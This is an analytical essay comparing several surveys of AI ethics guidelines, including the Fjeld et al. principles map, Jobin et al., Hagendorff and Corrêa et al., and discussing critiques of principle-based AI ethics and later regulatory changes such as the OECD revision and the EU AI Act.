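"Principled Artificial Intelligence" is more cautious about human rights than about convergence. It says that its sample is too small, and covers too short a time, to show a trend in how often documents refer to human rights. The claim about convergence rests on the same 36 documents, so it deserves the same caution.

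*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020), a survey of 22 well-known guidelines, allows a rough check. It records which of 22 issues each guideline discusses. The average number of issues per document was 13 in 2016, 10 in 2017, about 9 in 2018 and 12 in 2019. These averages show no steady rise, but each covers only three to nine documents, so one long text can change it a lot. The 2018 average is low largely because it includes brief lists from Google, IBM and OpenAI.

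Longer documents generally cover more themes. The engineering association IEEE discussed 14 issues in the 2016 draft of its guidelines and 18 in the 2019 edition, but the text grew from about 41,000 words to 108,000. Microsoft's principles covered six in 75 words. A newer document may therefore cover more themes only because it is longer.

Documents may also resemble each other because their authors borrowed. Floridi and Cowls recount that AI4People, a European forum Floridi chaired, adopted their framework of five principles. A European Commission expert group that included Floridi then largely adopted it too, and that group's guidelines influenced the OECD's principles. Floridi and Cowls list all three texts as containing all five principles. This shows some agreement, since governments don't have to endorse what they read, but it isn't evidence that the groups reached the same conclusions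 independently.

The best support for the convergence claim comes from a document published after the map. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted in November 2021, has ten principles, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025). Six of the map's themes appear in it in almost the same words: safety and security, privacy, accountability, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and human oversight. Professional responsibility partly matches multi-stakeholder governance, and human values partly matches the document's general commitment to human rights. Only UNESCO's "awareness and literacy" doesn't clearly fit any of the map's eight themes. The signatories included African and Latin American states, whose absence or scarcity weakened the original sample. But UNESCO's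 drafters could read all the earlier documents, so this agreement too may be partly due to borrowing.

### Why the surveys give different numbers

In the largest survey at the time, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents into 11 principles. Transparency was the most common, in 73 documents (87 percent), followed by justice and fairness in 68 and non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, in 60. No principle appeared in all 84, whereas Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in every document they surveyed.

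In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries. They started from two public inventories, added texts from web searches, and sorted the principles into 17 groups. The table compares all five surveys on two subjects they all cover, using the closest category in each.

| Survey | Documents | Categories | Privacy | Safety or avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
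| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 47 principles in 8 themes | 97% | 81% |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | 56% | 71% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 | 82% | 73% |
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 | 5 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 | about 69% | 78% |

Apart from the tiny sample of six, the figures for safety are close together, while those for privacy range from 56 to 97 percent. One reason is that the teams categorized topics differently. Jobin and colleagues put consent under freedom and autonomy, but on the map it is a privacy principle. A document that demanded consent without mentioning privacy would therefore count towards privacy on the map but not in their survey. They also put redress under justice, whereas the map has "ability to appeal" under accountability.

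Differences in how the two studies categorize principles can't explain the whole gap, though. The map's general privacy principle appears in 92 percent of its documents, even without counting consent or the other privacy principles. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the samples. Fjeld and colleagues chose prominent statements about AI in general, which were usually meant to be comprehensive. Jobin and colleagues also included texts with a narrower purpose, such as a German report on automated driving and a Finnish one on work and the economy, whose writers had less reason to cover every concern.

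Hagendorff counted more strictly, requiring an issue to be the explicit subject of at least one paragraph unless the whole document consisted of brief mentions. Even so, privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 of the 22 guidelines and accountability in 17, or about 80 percent. Of the earlier results, this is perhaps the best support for Fjeld and colleagues' findings, because it doesn't depend on counting every passing mention. Hagendorff's category for human oversight, control and auditing appeared in only 12 of the 22 (55 percent), which also fits the map, where human control is one of the two least common themes.

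Floridi and Cowls also report 47 principles, but this is a coincidence. Theirs are items that six organisations listed, such as the individual Asilomar principles, while the map's 47 are categories the coders made. Floridi and Cowls reached their number after leaving out five Asilomar items about research and five of the Partnership on AI's eight tenets. They then grouped the 47 under the four traditional principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. With categories this broad, it would be hard to find disagreement among six documents on AI ethics.

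The surveys differ most on catastrophic risk. Hagendorff wrote in the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats. This seems to be a mistake, since his sample included the Asilomar principles, which name existential risks. On the map, a third of documents address long-term effects. Corrêa and colleagues classed only about 2 percent of documents as concerned mainly with long-term problems, but 52 percent as concerned with both short- and long-term ones, a category that also included job losses and environmental damage. None of these figures reliably measures how many publishers worried about losing control of AI.

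### What the larger survey adds

Corrêa and colleagues improved on the map's method. After team members had coded their shares of the 200 documents, one person reviewed them all, which should have made the coding more consistent. They also published their data, and complained that no earlier survey had done so in a form that would let others replicate the findings.

Corrêa and colleagues found the same five leading groups of principles in North America and Europe. In Asia, beneficence and non-maleficence, at 74 percent, replaced accountability in the top five. The agreement is broad, but the sample was geographically uneven. Almost a third of the documents came from the United States, 11 from China and one from Africa. Jobin and colleagues' sample had a similar imbalance, and more than doubling its size did not correct it. Corrêa and colleagues suspect that the imbalance comes partly from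 searching for "guidelines", which would miss the data protection laws that 17 African Union members had.

Their data also include a comparison by date, which the map lacks. In 2014 the most cited principles were fairness, reliability and dignity, while transparency was not in the top ten. Accountability, beneficence and privacy gained ground in 2016, and by 2018 transparency was the dominant concern. Priorities were therefore still changing during the years the map covers. This doesn't contradict the claim that documents were covering more of the same themes, since a publisher can add a theme while changing which ones it emphasizes, but the word "core" implies that priorities were more settled than they were.

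These results aren't a replication of the map, because some similarity was built in. Corrêa and colleagues took their first list of principles from earlier surveys and copied Fjeld and colleagues' practice of grouping principles into themes. A proper test would have a second team code the original 36 documents without seeing the first team's coding.

*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) cites the map among works whose principles come from fields such as medicine and bioethics, although Fjeld and colleagues took their categories from the documents themselves. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, objected to the general practice of looking for common ground. They found that public bodies, experts and companies had different priorities, and argued that picking out "primary principles" by frequency excludes many others. Their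 objection applies to the idea of a normative core, but less to the map as a whole, which also includes rare principles such as the right to erasure.

### Does agreement on words matter?

All these surveys count statements. Two critiques from 2019 question how much agreement on statements is worth, even if the counts are right.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, started from the resemblance between AI principles and those of medical ethics. Principles have had real influence in medicine, so one might expect the same in AI. Mittelstadt thought this unlikely because AI development differs from medicine in four ways:

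- Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. AI developers in private companies have no equivalent duty to the people their systems affect, and the companies' main duties are to shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history. Its codes changed after disasters, as when the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many fields and have no such shared tradition of what a good developer does.
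- Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and precedents that turn a principle into a decision about a case. Developers have few methods that anyone has proved to work in a commercial setting.
- A doctor can lose the licence to practise or face a malpractice suit. A software engineer whom a professional association expels can go on working.

Mittelstadt accepted that hospitals and drug companies need money too, but argued that strict regulation stops them from putting it ahead of patients, while AI companies generally faced no such restraint. The fourth difference has the best evidence. Mittelstadt cited a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing association, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A wider meta-analysis found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes worked only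 where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

But these differences between medicine and AI development aren't permanent. Medicine had to acquire its review boards and licensing rules, and Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI. His argument is therefore strong against relying on principles alone, but weaker against adopting them as a first step.

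In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) saw wide agreement that AI should serve the common good and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy, but found such principles too broad to guide practice. They proposed studying the tensions that arise when people try to apply several principles together. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’* gives an example from a related report: automation can make life more convenient but also reduce people's dignity and self-fulfilment.

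Jobin and colleagues describe a sharper conflict between reducing bias and respecting privacy. To make an AI system less biased, developers may need larger and more varied datasets, which means collecting more information, especially about minorities. But respecting privacy may require letting those same people withhold it. A document that endorses both fairness and privacy counts toward both themes on the map, even if its publisher never considered what to do when they conflict.

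Publishers can also mean different things by the same principle. Corrêa and colleagues took the example of privacy from the mapping report. On their reading, a 2018 Chinese white paper allowed AI to gather more information about people than they had consented to share, while India's strategy paper called for the public to become aware enough to give real consent. Corrêa and colleagues praised the discussion of such differences as one of the report's "standout strengths".

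Fjeld and colleagues had conceded much of this. They warned readers not to assume that a document covering more themes is better, since a short one may suit its purpose. They also wrote that principles alone are unlikely to be more than gently persuasive, and that their effect depends on the laws, policies and professional habits around them. They were less clear about whether the themes are a core of agreement or only a list of subjects that people agree to discuss. The critiques and the report's own examples support the second reading.

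### What became of the norms

Some publishers have since changed their documents, including the OECD, which revised its principles in May 2024. In 2019 it had called for safe systems and for safeguards such as a capacity for human determination. It has now added, still only as a recommendation, that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Unlike the Public Voice's termination clause, this applies before human control is lost.

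Google's 2018 principles listed four kinds of AI application that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google published new principles without the list, but in them it still promises human oversight and refers to international law and human rights.

The map's method would not capture either change very well. The OECD's text would probably count towards safety and human control in both versions. Google's new text could still count towards human control and be marked for human rights, although the company had withdrawn its most specific promise. So if later documents covered the same themes, that alone would not show that the norms had held.

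Binding law has changed more. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98 percent of their documents as soft law, and only 4.5 percent proposed legally binding rules (a document could count as both). The European Union's binding AI Act became law in 2024. Its first prohibitions, which include certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, began to apply in February 2025. The Act also requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them. Once this requirement applies, companies that ignore it can be fined.

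The Act also refers to the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group, which links the statute to an earlier principles document. Mittelstadt had written that a principled approach could count as successful if AI ethics produced a regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. The Act doesn't go that far, since it regulates products and their providers without requiring developers to act in anyone's best interest. But it gives legal force in one large market to some of the map's more common principles, including human oversight and transparency.
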